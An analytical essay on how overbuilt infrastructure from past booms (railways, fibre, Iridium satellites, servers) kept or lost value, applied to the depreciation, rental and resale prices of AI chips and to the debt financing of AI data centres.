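The makers of new equipment also suffered. According to Noam, network companies halved their capital spending and the equipment industry collapsed. Cisco wrote off about $2.2 billion of unsold stock and parts in 2001. Revenue at Sun Microsystems, whose servers many internet start-ups had used, fell from $18.3 billion in the year to June 2001 to $11.4 billion two years later. Most of that fall came from customers who had stopped buying anything, but cheap used Sun machines made it worse. Buyers' savings came partly at the expense of Sun's workers, much as in the house-building slump after 2007.

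The data centres outlasted the servers inside them. Exodus, which rented out data centre space to internet companies, went bankrupt in September 2001. The British company Cable & Wireless agreed to buy most of it for about $850 million, which proved too much. Demand stayed weak, Cable & Wireless's American business also went bankrupt, and in 2004 a smaller company called Savvis bought that business's assets for $155 million. Savvis found enough customers to sell itself for about $2.5 billion in 2011.

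Iridium is the best-known case of an asset that nearly everybody had written off. The company, backed by Motorola, put 66 satellites into low orbit so that people could make phone calls from anywhere on Earth. According to Caslon, it invested around $6 billion, began service in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy the following August. Its phones were bulky and cost about $3,000, and ordinary mobile networks already covered most places business travellers went.

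Iridium's satellites worked, but keeping them in orbit cost tens of millions of dollars a month, however few people called. Motorola prepared to burn them up in the atmosphere. In late 2000 private investors bought the system for $25 million, less than half a cent for each dollar spent on it. They also negotiated much lower running costs, and the US Defense Department signed a two-year, $72 million contract for unlimited calls. Without that contract the satellites might well have been destroyed. They were designed to last five to eight years, but many worked for nearly twenty. By the time the company finished replacing them, it had more than a million subscribers.

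Iridium's second owners did very well, but that does not make the original $6 billion a good investment. In 2008 the company earned around $100 million before interest, tax and depreciation. Even if it had earned that much every year from 2001 to 2017, those earnings would have been worth only about $900 million in 2000, discounted at 8% a year, or 15% of the original cost. Soldiers, sailors and rescue teams valued the service at more than they paid for it, so the loss to society as a whole was smaller than 85%, but probably still most of the money.

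Three similar satellite companies, Globalstar, ICO and Orbcomm, also went bankrupt. Investors bought control of Globalstar in 2004 for $43 million, but within three years its satellites' transmitters were failing and customers could not rely on it for calls. ICO put one working satellite in orbit, and ten others it had ordered went into storage. Much of the difference between Globalstar and Iridium was the condition of their satellites, which nobody could repair from the ground.

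### Comparing the assets

| Asset | Physical life | Speed of technical change | Alternative uses | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Decades for track, far longer for the route | Slow | Few for the track, but any passengers or goods would do | About half of revenue |
| American railways | Much the same | Slow | Limited by differing gauges | More than half of revenue |
| Fibre and ducts | Decades | Slow for the glass, fast for the equipment at the ends | Any kind of data | Very low for unused strands |
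| Servers and switches | Perhaps ten years | Very fast | Many, in almost any office | Power, space and licences, soon more than the machine is worth |
| Iridium's satellites | Five to eight years expected, nearly twenty achieved | Fast among rivals on the ground | Armed forces, ships, rescue teams | High, and almost the same for one caller or a million |

Whether an asset survived the first few years after a bust depended on its running costs. An owner can leave fibre in the ground at almost no cost while waiting for customers. A satellite system costs money to run every month, which is why Iridium was nearly destroyed even though it worked. Railways were in between, since their owners had to pay staff and mend track but could usually earn enough to do so.

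Whether the wait for demand was worthwhile depended on how long the asset lasted and how quickly technology changed. Suppose a network has five times the capacity its customers need, and demand grows by 40% a year. Demand will catch up in a little under five years. A duct that lasts fifty years will still have most of its life left by then, but a server will be close to worthless. Growth of 15% a year would stretch the wait to more than eleven years, about as long as British railways took to regain their earlier revenue per mile.

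Technical change also affected fibre and servers differently. Better equipment at the ends of a fibre raised the capacity of cables already in the ground, so owners of old fibre gained from new inventions. Faster servers only made slower ones less worth running.

Having alternative uses did not reliably preserve an asset's value. Servers lost most of their value even though almost anyone could use them, while railway track, which has almost no other use, stayed in service for a century. Easy resale helps an owner find a buyer quickly, but it doesn't stop the asset from going out of date.

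### Does overbuilt infrastructure always find a use?

Fibre and the railways eventually filled up, and most of what investors lost on them went to customers or later owners. This partly supports a common view of the telecoms bust, stated by O'Trakoun, that the investment was not wasted because demand eventually caught up. But much of the fibre went unused for over a decade, and some of the railways carried traffic that other lines could have taken.

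The examples people choose are also the ones that survived, such as railways and old cables. Few people notice a canal that closed in 1870. EconoFact mentions that railways made the canals of the early nineteenth century redundant. Pennsylvania spent well over $10 million on a system of canals and inclined railways across the Appalachian mountains, finishing it in 1834. In 1857 it sold the system for a good price, $7.5 million, to the Pennsylvania Railroad, whose own line ran the same way. The railway closed large parts of the system within a few years because it had little reason to keep them open, even though they still worked.

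By 1916, companies had built more than 15,000 miles of electric railway between American towns, just as cars and buses were becoming cheap. Nearly all of it had closed by the 1950s, though the track could have lasted much longer. Metricom, a wireless internet company that raised more than $1 billion during the telecoms boom, went bankrupt in 2001, and its network sold for about $8 million. The buyer restarted the service in only a couple of cities, and it closed for good a few years later. Iridium, which sold on similar terms, did much better, but that would have been hard to predict at the time of sale.

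Nobody seems to have thoroughly counted how many of the networks that investors overbuilt, including the forgotten ones, eventually found a use, and the handful of cases here can't give a reliable rate. Even Britain's three railway manias had different results. Odlyzko told Harford that the 1830s boom eventually succeeded for investors who persevered, while it is debatable whether the social gains from the 1860s boom outweighed the private losses. The 1840s mania falls between them, with heavy losses for investors and a useful but wasteful network for everyone else.

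The success of the 1830s railway boom also helped cause the disaster that followed. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes that boom as giant, wildly speculative and profitable. Share prices crashed in 1837, but the railways still opened, and within a few years selling looked like a mistake. When prices started to fall in 1845, investors remembered this and kept paying for construction, believing that traffic would again make the railways profitable.

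## How long AI chips keep their value

AI chips are more like the servers resold after 2001 than like the fibre, and computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a data centre. The cost of a bust therefore depends heavily on how long the chips stay worth running. People who argue about this often define a chip's life differently.

### Three kinds of life

A chip's physical life is how long it keeps working. For *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Cao, Guo and colleagues bought 128 used Nvidia V100s, a data-centre chip from 2018, for around $200 each in 2024. They removed the faulty ones after a stress test and ran language models on the rest for a year. Chips develop more faults under heavy use. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, chip faults interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days, according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*. That is a fault rate of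 6% to 9% a year, depending on which faults count. Even at 9%, more than half the chips would run for six years without a fault.

An asset's economic life is how long it earns more than it costs to run. It usually ends because something newer does the same job more cheaply. Economists estimate how fast an asset loses value from how quickly its rental income falls as it ages. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies this method to AI models. On one large marketplace, a leading model lost about 96% of its share of revenue within a year of its launch. A chip should have a longer economic life because it can also run newer models.

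Book life is how long the owner assumes, for accounting purposes, that an asset will last. Changing it affects reported profit but not how much money a chip earns.

### When to switch off an old chip

Running an H100 costs its owner about 50 cents an hour, assuming the chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, networking and cooling. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs 11 cents an hour. Data-centre space with a power connection, at $150 a month per kilowatt, costs another 29 cents, and repairs and staff perhaps 10 cents.

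An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, so its owner would have kept $2.45 after running costs of $0.50. Rent would have to fall by 83% before the owner would save money by switching the chip off. That would take about eight years if rents fell by 20% a year, or three and a half if they fell by 40%. The price the owner paid for the chip doesn't affect this decision, because that money is already spent.

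In a data centre that can't get more electricity, however, an old chip takes up power that a newer one could use. The table compares an H100 with a new B300 that costs $68,000, including its share of the server. The B300 uses about 2.1 kilowatts and has to earn back its cost plus a 10% return over six years. It could rent for $10.85 an hour on short terms in late November, but *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) puts the price of a six-year contract for a chip of that generation at about $4 an hour.

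| Per hour | H100 already owned | New B300, short-term rent | New B300, six-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $2.95 | $10.85 | $4.00 |
| Running costs | $0.50 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| Payment for the new chip | n/a | $1.78 | $1.78 |
| Left over per chip | $2.45 | $8.37 | $1.52 |
| **Left over per kilowatt** | **$1.75** | **$3.99** | **$0.72** |

At short-term rents, the owner should replace the H100 at once if B300s are available and those rents will last. At the six-year price, the H100 is worth keeping until its rent drops below about $1.51. If rents fall by 20% a year, that happens after three years instead of eight. The same chip can therefore have a shorter economic life in a crowded data centre than where power is plentiful.

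Based on speeds measured by Cao and colleagues, matching one B200 takes about 36 used V100s on a small language model and about 375 on a large one. If each V100 draws its full 300 watts, electricity for the chips alone costs about $7,600 a year for the small model and $79,000 for the large one, compared with about $75,000 to buy a new B200. The V100s can therefore still do small jobs where electricity is cheap, but they couldn't compete on the large model even if they were free.

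### Five years or six

Most of the large cloud companies used to spread the cost of a server over three or four years. According to Philpot, they began lengthening this period in 2020, and by 2023 Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all settled on six years. In early 2025, citing the faster pace of AI technology, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers to five years, which lowered its net income by $677 million over nine months. In the same quarter, Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to five and a half years, which reduced its depreciation by $2.9 billion. Among the neoclouds, Nebius uses four years, Lambda five and CoreWeave six, although all three rent out much the same chips.

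Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks the true useful life of AI chips is two to three years. He estimates that the industry will understate its depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He has also bet against Nvidia's shares, so he stands to gain if other investors come to agree with him.

A company that buys $60 billion of chips every year would charge $30 billion against profit in the third year if it spread the cost of each purchase over six years, and $60 billion if it spread it over three. By the sixth year both schedules charge $60 billion, because the longer one then covers six years of purchases and the shorter one still covers three. Burry's complaint is therefore strongest while spending is growing fast, as it is now. If the chips last only three years, the company on the six-year schedule will also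 overstate their value by about $90 billion by the sixth year, which it must eventually write off.

Burry's figure now looks low under his own assumptions. If 68% of the hyperscalers' spending in 2025 and 2026 went on equipment, depreciating that equipment alone over three years instead of six would add more than $300 billion to depreciation between 2026 and 2028. Some of the equipment isn't for AI, and networking gear may last longer than chips, so the real increase would be smaller.

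Supporters of long book lives often cite how long cloud companies keep old chips on offer. Microsoft withdrew its V100 service in September 2025, about seven and a half years after the chip came out. This shows that some demand for V100s lasted that long, but Microsoft may have bought some of them years after the launch, and a chip bought in 2021 would have served for only four years. CoreWeave re-rented a batch of H100s at 95% of the original price when their first contract ended. That is better evidence because it covers the same chips at two dates, but it comes from one company at a time when chips were scarce.

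### Kshirsagar's argument

Nvidia responds to critics that older chips can still do less demanding work. An owner might use a new chip to train a leading model for a year or two, then to answer customers' questions, and finally to run jobs that can wait overnight. Owners who no longer need a chip can sell it to someone with less demanding work.

Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, accepts the logic but doubts the market is big enough. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, written in December 2025, he argues that resale can justify five- and six-year lives only if three things are true:

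1. There are enough buyers to absorb the old chips at a decent price.
2. New chips don't arrive faster than those buyers can take the old ones.
3. Rents for old chips are high enough to show that people want them.

Kshirsagar points out that Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year, and that the likely buyers of used chips are a far smaller market. Most businesses rent computing from a cloud company and have nowhere to install chips. The argument is strong for forced sales but weaker for the lives companies assign to chips in their accounts, since a hyperscaler can move its own chips to less demanding work without selling any.

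Past resales are also less reassuring than they look, because so few chips have reached that age. Nvidia's data-centre sales were about $15 billion in the year to January 2023, and they are now five times that in a single quarter. Buyers in 2026 easily absorbed the small number of chips from 2020 to 2022. The chips from 2025 to 2027 will be a much harder test, because JPMorgan estimates that nearly 50 million will ship in those three years (reported by the news site The Information, cited in Parekh 2026, *AI*).

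Kshirsagar's evidence that new supply lowers the value of older chips is an analogy with Tesla. When Tesla cut the price of its new cars, used ones lost 25–30% of their value in a year, since few people will buy an old car for the price of a new one. Nvidia hasn't cut its prices, but it launches a new chip roughly every year, and one that does more work for the same money has a similar effect. Kshirsagar goes too far in concluding that the H100 will become uneconomical at any rent in data centres short of power. He cites a figure that Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient as their predecessors, but Philpot gives this as "up to" 25 times, and only for certain kinds of inference. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) cites Nvidia benchmarks in which the B200 trains models about twice as fast as the H100.

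Kshirsagar's most direct evidence was rents. The rent for an H100 had fallen from over $8 an hour to around $2.50, and the data firm Silicon Data put it at $2.10 on 17 December 2025, with the A100 at $1.35. He thought this covered only running costs and a small margin. In the example above, an H100 costs 50 cents an hour to run, so running costs would have to be about four times higher for him to be right. He was closer to right if the rent also had to pay for the chip. An H100 that cost $40,000, including its share of the server, must rent for about $1.55 an hour to cover its running costs and earn a 10% return over six years of constant use, or $2.33 over three.

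Kshirsagar adds that a used chip is worth little without power, cooling and people who know how to run it. Most companies that have all three would themselves be selling chips.

### The fall in rents to late 2025

When ChatGPT took off, buyers couldn't get enough H100s and short-term rents soared, but supply later caught up. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives two price series. One combines prices from many providers, and the other covers one-year contracts, which large customers negotiate privately.

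| H100, per hour | Combined index | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

Between late 2023 and October 2025, rents fell by 57% on the combined index and by about 43% on one-year contracts. Kshirsagar's figure of 70% starts from the peak of the short-term market. All three figures are reasonable, but they measure slightly different things. Most chips by value are rented on longer contracts, so the smallest fall, about 24% a year, is probably the best guide to what owners lost. At that rate, an H100 rented at $2.98 in late 2023, the midpoint of the range for one-year contracts, would reach the 50-cent switch-off point after six and a half years. This is slightly longer than the book life that Burry calls too generous.

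### The recovery of 2026

One-year H100 rents rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, though late in 2025 most people in the industry had expected them to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. Labs needed more computing for generating images and video and for AI agents, which take many steps to complete long tasks. Memory prices also jumped, which made new servers more expensive and led some operators to delay new data centres. Short-term capacity sold out, and some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years before. Others paid above current rents to reserve chips for later, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April.

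Rents for older chips rose too. Carmen Li, chief executive of Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that neoclouds' short-term rents for the A100, H100 and B200 had each risen 15–20% since January. The A100 was then about six years old, so a company that depreciates its chips over six years would have fully depreciated its first A100s. By mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, 4.6% more than a month earlier, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

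So the rental market, which Kshirsagar had used as his test, moved against his view within weeks. His other two conditions depend on how many old chips are put up for sale, and very few had been.

In one deal from this period, chips did pass to a second user. SpaceX had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data centre to its others, partly because the chips didn't match. Citing Bloomberg, Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic rented it for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX couldn't use the chips well, but they were still valuable to a rival, which fits Nvidia's argument. However, Anthropic was desperate for computing power at the time, and the chips didn't have to be moved.

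### November 2026

In the last week of November SemiAnalysis told its clients that it saw signs of a wider cooling in rents. News sites in several countries covered this, but most of their facts come from that one note. It contained two pieces of news about SpaceX:

- SpaceX had cut the rent for small groups of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, roughly what its biggest customers already paid.
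- Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to others from early 2027 for about $5 an hour.

Ornn, whose index is based on completed rentals, put the H200 at $6.53 at the time, so SpaceX was asking about 23% less. Parekh also reports, using Ornn's figures, that the price of the B300 had fallen by 24% since mid-October, the H200 by 16% and the B200 by about 9% since early November. New American rules were stopping Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in South-East Asia, which would probably send more chips to the United States. SpaceX had particular reasons to offer lower prices first, because many of its leases are short and it will install a large number of Nvidia's next chips in 2027.

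Elon Musk disputed that Anthropic was pulling back from renting SpaceX's computing power. He said Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting, and on a much larger scale (凤凰网, *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商*, 2026). But earlier that month, an Anthropic executive had told analysts that the arrangement wouldn't last beyond the middle of 2027. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, and after early 2027 the contract can end with 90 days' notice. Musk and SemiAnalysis could both be right, since a customer may hand back old chips to rent newer ones.

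The fall was also uneven. In the week to 28 November, the H200's rental price rose by 14.7% to $6.88, the B200's by 4.7% and the H100's by 2.1%, while the B300's fell by 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). B200 rents were also still far higher than in August. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said that some start-ups were quietly trying to pass on rented servers they didn't need.

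Even SpaceX's reduced price of $5 an hour is about ten times the running cost in the example, so nobody is close to switching off an H200. An owner who bought chips in October expecting $15 an hour for years paid too much for them.

### Why the indexes disagree

Anyone who wanted to know what a B200 cost to rent in April 2026 could have found at least four answers.

| Publisher | What it covers | B200 per hour |
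|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Prices from many providers, with large clouds counting for more | $3.68 |
| Compute Desk | Privately negotiated deals | $3.82 |
| Ornn, in Tunguz | Completed rentals | $4.95 |
| Compute Desk | Neoclouds' advertised prices | $5.24 |

The two Compute Desk figures differ because large customers negotiate discounts. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* found that these customers paid 27% less than the advertised price for a B200 and 22% less for a B300. Timing explains some of the remaining difference between the quoted prices. Ornn's price more than doubled between early March and mid-April, from $2.31 to the $4.95 that Tunguz quotes, so a monthly average would differ greatly from a reading in one week.

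Advertised prices can also fail to reflect a shortage. Providers that rent chips by the hour usually keep the same price for months, so the listed price doesn't change even when every chip is taken. This is probably why the combined H100 index hardly moved between October 2025 and March 2026 while one-year contract prices rose by almost 40%. SemiAnalysis bases its contract series on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers and publishes the middle half of the answers.

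Rental prices for the same chip also vary widely by provider. Microsoft charged $6.98 an hour for an H100 in October 2025, when specialist firms ("neoclouds") charged less than $3. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* lists separate hyperscaler and neocloud indexes for the H100 and A100 for this reason. A combined index would move whenever the mix of providers changed, even if none of them changed its prices.

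Most of these publishers also do business in the market they measure. SemiAnalysis helps customers find chips to rent and advises lenders, Carmen Li sells refurbished chips, and Barkr sells valuations to lenders. This doesn't make their numbers wrong, but a movement that appears in several of them, such as the rise in early 2026, is stronger evidence than a movement in just one.

### What used chips sell for

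Evidence on resale prices is much thinner than evidence on rents, and a lot of what passes for it is asking prices.

Reported resale prices vary widely, and the A100 is the best example. In early 2026 Cao and colleagues found the smaller version listed on eBay for $1,900, while Philpot found refurbished A100s advertised from about $7,800. Barkr said A100s were selling for $10,000 to $15,000. Some of the gap is between versions of the chip, and some is between bare parts and tested ones with a warranty. Buyers also pay more for complete servers, and Barkr finds that servers with eight chips sell about four times as fast as single cards.

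A $1,900 A100 looks very cheap relative to its rent. At $1.35 an hour, with running costs of perhaps 33 cents an hour, it would earn back its price in less than three months. It's cheap because a bare chip earns nothing until it is in a working server with power and a customer, and those are scarce. This supports Kshirsagar's point that chips need data centres. It also means that a lender who seized a neocloud's chips would probably get much more for them installed and running than removed from the data centre.

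Cao and colleagues also fitted curves to eBay prices as the V100 and A100 aged. Here they are beside a six-year book life, as percentages of the original price:

| Years since launch | Six-year book value | V100 | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 37% | 73% |
| 5 | 17% | 18% | 42% |
| 6 | 0% | 7% | 13% |

A six-year depreciation schedule looks about right for the V100 and too short for the A100. But the resale price depends on the age of the design, while the book value depends on when the owner bought the chip. An A100 bought at full price two years after launch would have been worth 13% of that price four years later, when its book value was still 33%. The curves rest on only a few data points, so they are better as a rough guide than as a forecast.

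For the H100, resale and rental prices have moved in opposite directions. Barkr's index of used-chip prices, which adjusts for the type of chip, reached a record in March 2026, 18% above its July 2024 level, while H100 rents were 60–70% below their peak by Barkr's measure. Barkr concludes that rents are a poor guide to what a chip is worth. A simpler explanation may be that buyers in 2024 never expected rents of $8 an hour to last, so they never paid prices based on them. In the long run, a used chip can't be worth more than the rent it will earn after costs, unless the buyer has another reason to own it.

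Later in 2026, sellers were asking $246,000 for a refurbished server with eight H100s, or $30,750 per chip. That was 76% of the price of a new server, according to Hashrate Index's *Announcement*, which reports advertised prices, not completed sales. A buyer at that price would recover the money in about a year and a half if the chip stayed fully rented at $2.95 an hour. Sellers would ask for more if they were sure of that rent for several years, so they seem to expect it to fall.

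Some chips may have no resale price. Google and Amazon design their own chips to run their own software. In *Valuing AI Servers* (2026), the valuation firm Kroll doubts that a company like Google would share the code a buyer would need, and thinks it might destroy the chips instead. That seems less likely now that Google has started selling its chips to outside customers, as EconoTimes reports. Kroll also estimates that software, warranties and support make up 30–40% of the cost of an advanced AI server, and a second owner may not get all of these.

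### Why a shortage is a poor test

The recovery of 2026 shows that old chips can earn good money when demand for computing exceeds supply. SemiAnalysis likewise said of the spring that all computing would be in demand, whatever its relative performance. Barkr correctly notes that no modern AI data centre has closed for lack of customers, but this is very weak evidence about what would happen in a bust, because there hasn't been one.

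In a bust, the order in which owners switch off chips would matter more than it does now, and the chips that cost the most to run for the work they do would go first. Suppose a B300 does the work of three H100s. It costs 70 cents an hour to run, or about 23 cents for each H100's worth of work. If thousands of B300s are idle, their owners will accept anything above 23 cents. An H100 costs 50 cents an hour to run, so its owner can't match that price and switches it off, even though it still works. Power stations compete in the same way, and those with the most expensive fuel close first.

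This makes the effect of a bust on old chips hard to predict from today's rents. Companies would order fewer new chips and data centres would have spare power, so old chips would no longer be using electricity that new ones needed, which would help the old chips keep their value. But the newest chips, bought during the boom, would already be installed and would compete for the remaining work. I think this competition would usually have the stronger effect, at least for the first two or three years, because the industry has recently bought so many more chips than before.

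The most likely buyers would also have too many chips. American export controls already rule out legal sales of advanced chips to China, which Barkr says lenders often forget when they estimate what a forced sale would raise. The remaining buyers would be universities, small firms and companies with very cheap electricity, and they couldn't buy many millions of chips quickly.

Nvidia has backed its view that chips last by guaranteeing some neoclouds a minimum rent for six years, according to Nishball and colleagues. In their example, the guaranteed rent starts at $3.68 an hour and averages $2.36, which is well above running costs but would leave the neocloud with a return of about zero. The guarantee is better evidence than a spokesperson's statement, because Nvidia would lose money if nobody wanted the chips in year six. But Nvidia made the promise during a shortage, and it profits from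 each chip the promise helps to sell.

A proper test of how long AI chips keep their value requires a period when owners are trying to rent out old chips while newer ones sit idle. The most useful evidence would be the price of a large block of chips that a failed company had to sell, with separate prices for chips in a working data centre and chips in a warehouse. Rents for H100s during a period of falling demand would also help, as would figures on how many chips owners had switched off, which nobody currently publishes.

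SpaceX's 50,000 H200s may provide an early, partial test in 2027. If SpaceX can rent them out at around $5 an hour while B300 rents keep falling, that would be decent evidence for Nvidia's argument. If it has to keep cutting the price, the next question is how close the price gets to 50 cents an hour.

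## Debt backed by AI equipment, and how a bust would spread

An owner with no debts would keep renting out an H100 until the rent fell to its running cost of about 50 cents an hour. An owner who borrowed to buy the chip would need a much higher rent to stay solvent. Suppose a neocloud borrowed 80% of the chip's $40,000 cost at 10% interest, repayable over five years. The loan payments come to about 96 cents an hour, so the neocloud needs a rent of $1.46 to cover them and the running costs. If rents settle at $1, the chip is still worth running, but the neocloud can't make its full loan payments. Someone else would probably take over the chip and keep renting it out, and the lender would be short of money.

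### From profits to borrowing

Until 2026 the hyperscalers paid for most of their data centres with profits from their older businesses. *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026) reports the European Central Bank's finding that most of them had negative free cash flow in 2026, meaning they spent more on building than their operations brought in. They borrowed to cover the gap. In the American market alone they sold more than $200 billion of bonds that year, so they now rival banks and other financial companies as the largest issuers. They also owe around €40 billion on bonds in euros, and account for almost 8% of highly rated euro-denominated bonds with more than ten years to run.

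These bonds are fairly safe because the whole company has to repay them. Microsoft could close every AI data centre it owns and still pay its bondholders from sales of office software. Even so, the extra interest investors demand on hyperscaler bonds has risen compared with other companies that have the same credit rating, especially on the longest bonds. The ECB thinks this may mean that investors find the ratings too generous.

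Other borrowers in the boom have less to fall back on. A developer often sets up a separate company to own one data centre, and that company borrows against the building and the tenant's rent. Many of the lenders are private credit funds, which lend money from insurers, pension schemes and rich individuals and publish little about their loans. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, put private credit worldwide at $1.5–2 trillion at the end of 2024. That total covers loans to all kinds of companies but is concentrated in technology.

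Neoclouds borrow against their chips. CoreWeave set the pattern with loans of $2.3 billion in 2023 and $7.5 billion in 2024, both from lenders led by the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar. As security, CoreWeave pledged the chips and its contracts with the customers who had agreed to rent them. AI labs can borrow this way too. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion debt facility that xAI signed in June 2025. If xAI defaults, its lenders may take over Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they are repaid.

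The Federal Reserve and the ECB both tried to measure this in November 2026. The table combines figures from Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) with those Colliander reports.

| What they counted | Who counted it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing, 2026 up to October | Fed | over $680bn |
| The same, in the whole of 2023 | Fed | $130bn |
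| Publicly traded debt for advanced computing, outstanding | Fed | over $1.1tn |
| Leases signed but not yet started, seven companies | Fed | over $1tn |
| Take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees, seven companies | Fed | over $2tn |
| All off-balance-sheet commitments, eight companies | ECB | over $4tn |

Advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the highly rated bonds that American companies outside finance issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. Investors in broad bond funds have therefore been helping to finance the AI boom, probably without choosing to.

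### Promises that accountants don't count as debt

The bottom three rows of the table are the hardest to interpret. Suppose a hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease, at $100 million a year, on a data centre that will open in 2028. Under American accounting rules, the lease becomes a liability only when the building goes into use, so it stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet for two years. The developer can still borrow against the signed lease. The ECB calls such promises "debt-like in economic terms" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Data Centers*, also criticises the whole structure for raising borrowing and hiding risk while protecting the hyperscalers' credit ratings.

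The totals are larger than the equivalent debt would be, though. The Fed adds up the payments, so it counts that lease as $1.5 billion, but at 6% interest the payments are worth only about $970 million today. The hyperscaler also gets a working data centre in return. The commitments overlap too. If Anthropic promises to rent computing from Amazon, and Amazon leases a building to provide it, the ECB's total includes both promises, although there is only one building. Anthropic may account for most of the gap between the Fed's $3 trillion and the ECB's $4 trillion, because it is the only company on the ECB's list and not on the Fed's, and its commitments were about $900 billion by the autumn.

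In a bust, the overlap means one default can cause losses at several companies. If Anthropic can't pay Amazon, Amazon still owes rent to the developer, and the developer still owes its lender. The losses can spread until they reach a company rich enough to absorb them.

A rich company sometimes absorbs losses it has no contractual duty to cover. In December 2007 Citigroup moved $49 billion of assets onto its balance sheet from investment vehicles it had set up to keep them off it, because it wanted to avoid downgrades and fire sales. Both central banks think something similar could happen with AI. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports the Fed's warning that large technology companies may end up taking the losses of weaker firms they support. Citigroup's vehicles had borrowed for weeks or months at a time and ran out of money when lenders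 would not renew. A collapse that fast is unlikely with AI debt, because most AI loans and leases run for years.

### A loan against 100 worth of chips

The advance rate is the share of an asset's value that a lender will lend against it. Take a cluster of chips worth 100 and an advance rate of 80%. The lender puts in 80 and the neocloud puts in 20. Here is how the loan could go wrong in its first few months:

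1. The neocloud's main customer leaves, and the neocloud can't find another at a rent that covers the loan payments.
2. Used chips have meanwhile halved in price, so the cluster would fetch 50. The neocloud's 20 is gone, and the lender is 30 short.
3. The neocloud misses a payment and the lender takes the cluster. It doesn't know how to run one, and every month of delay costs money, so it sells quickly.
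4. The companies that could use the chips best are short of money too, which makes this a fire sale. The cluster goes for 40, and the lender loses 40, half of what it lent.

A lower advance rate protects the lender from most of this.

| Advance rate | Loan | Lender's loss if the cluster sells for 50 | Lender's loss if it sells for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| 65% | 65 | 15 | 25 |
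| 50% | 50 | 0 | 10 |

The lender's risk also falls as the neocloud repays the loan. If it repays 16 a year, it owes 48 after two years, and selling the chips for 50 would cover that. Lenders who finance chips are relying on the debt shrinking faster than the chips lose value, so most of their risk is in the first two years. The risk is lower if the neocloud's customer contract lasts as long as the loan and the customer can pay.

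Step 3 is probably the most optimistic part of the example for the lender. McNulty points out that a cluster's value depends on how well it runs and on whether the engineers who know its quirks are still there. They may leave as soon as their employer stops paying them.

The sale also affects people who had nothing to do with the loan. Suppose a second neocloud has an identical cluster and customers who all pay on time, but it owes 60 on a loan that is due and needs a new one. Last year a lender would have offered 80. Now the lender's appraiser values the cluster at 40, based on the latest sale, and the lender has cut its advance rate to 60% because of what happened, so the most it will lend is 24. The second neocloud has to find the other 36 in cash. If it can't, its chips go on the market as well and push the price down further.

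In this example, the price of chips fell by 60%, but the amount a neocloud could borrow fell by 70%. Each lender is acting sensibly, but together they turn one failure into several. The reverse happens during a boom, when rising prices and generous advance rates let neoclouds buy more chips, which supports the price.

The weak point of this debt is that much of it will need refinancing. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (December 2025) reported that loans for data centres then under construction would need replacing in three to five years. In the same article, Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, raised the possibility that a glut would leave some data centres uneconomic and some of their owners bankrupt.

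The Fed also raised interest rates in the autumn of 2026, and The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* connects the increase with strain on companies that borrow for chips. The effect on chip loans is small. Raising the rate on the loan at the start of this section from 10% to 12% adds about 5 cents an hour to the rent the H100 has to earn, and rents sometimes move by more than that in a week. The effect on building loans is larger because they run for longer. On a 20-year loan, the same increase raises the yearly payment by about 14%.

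### Who has promised to cover a low price

Used AI equipment is hard to value, so lenders look for someone else to take the risk that it loses value. One way to do this is through a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the owner or lender if an asset is worth less than an agreed sum on a set date.

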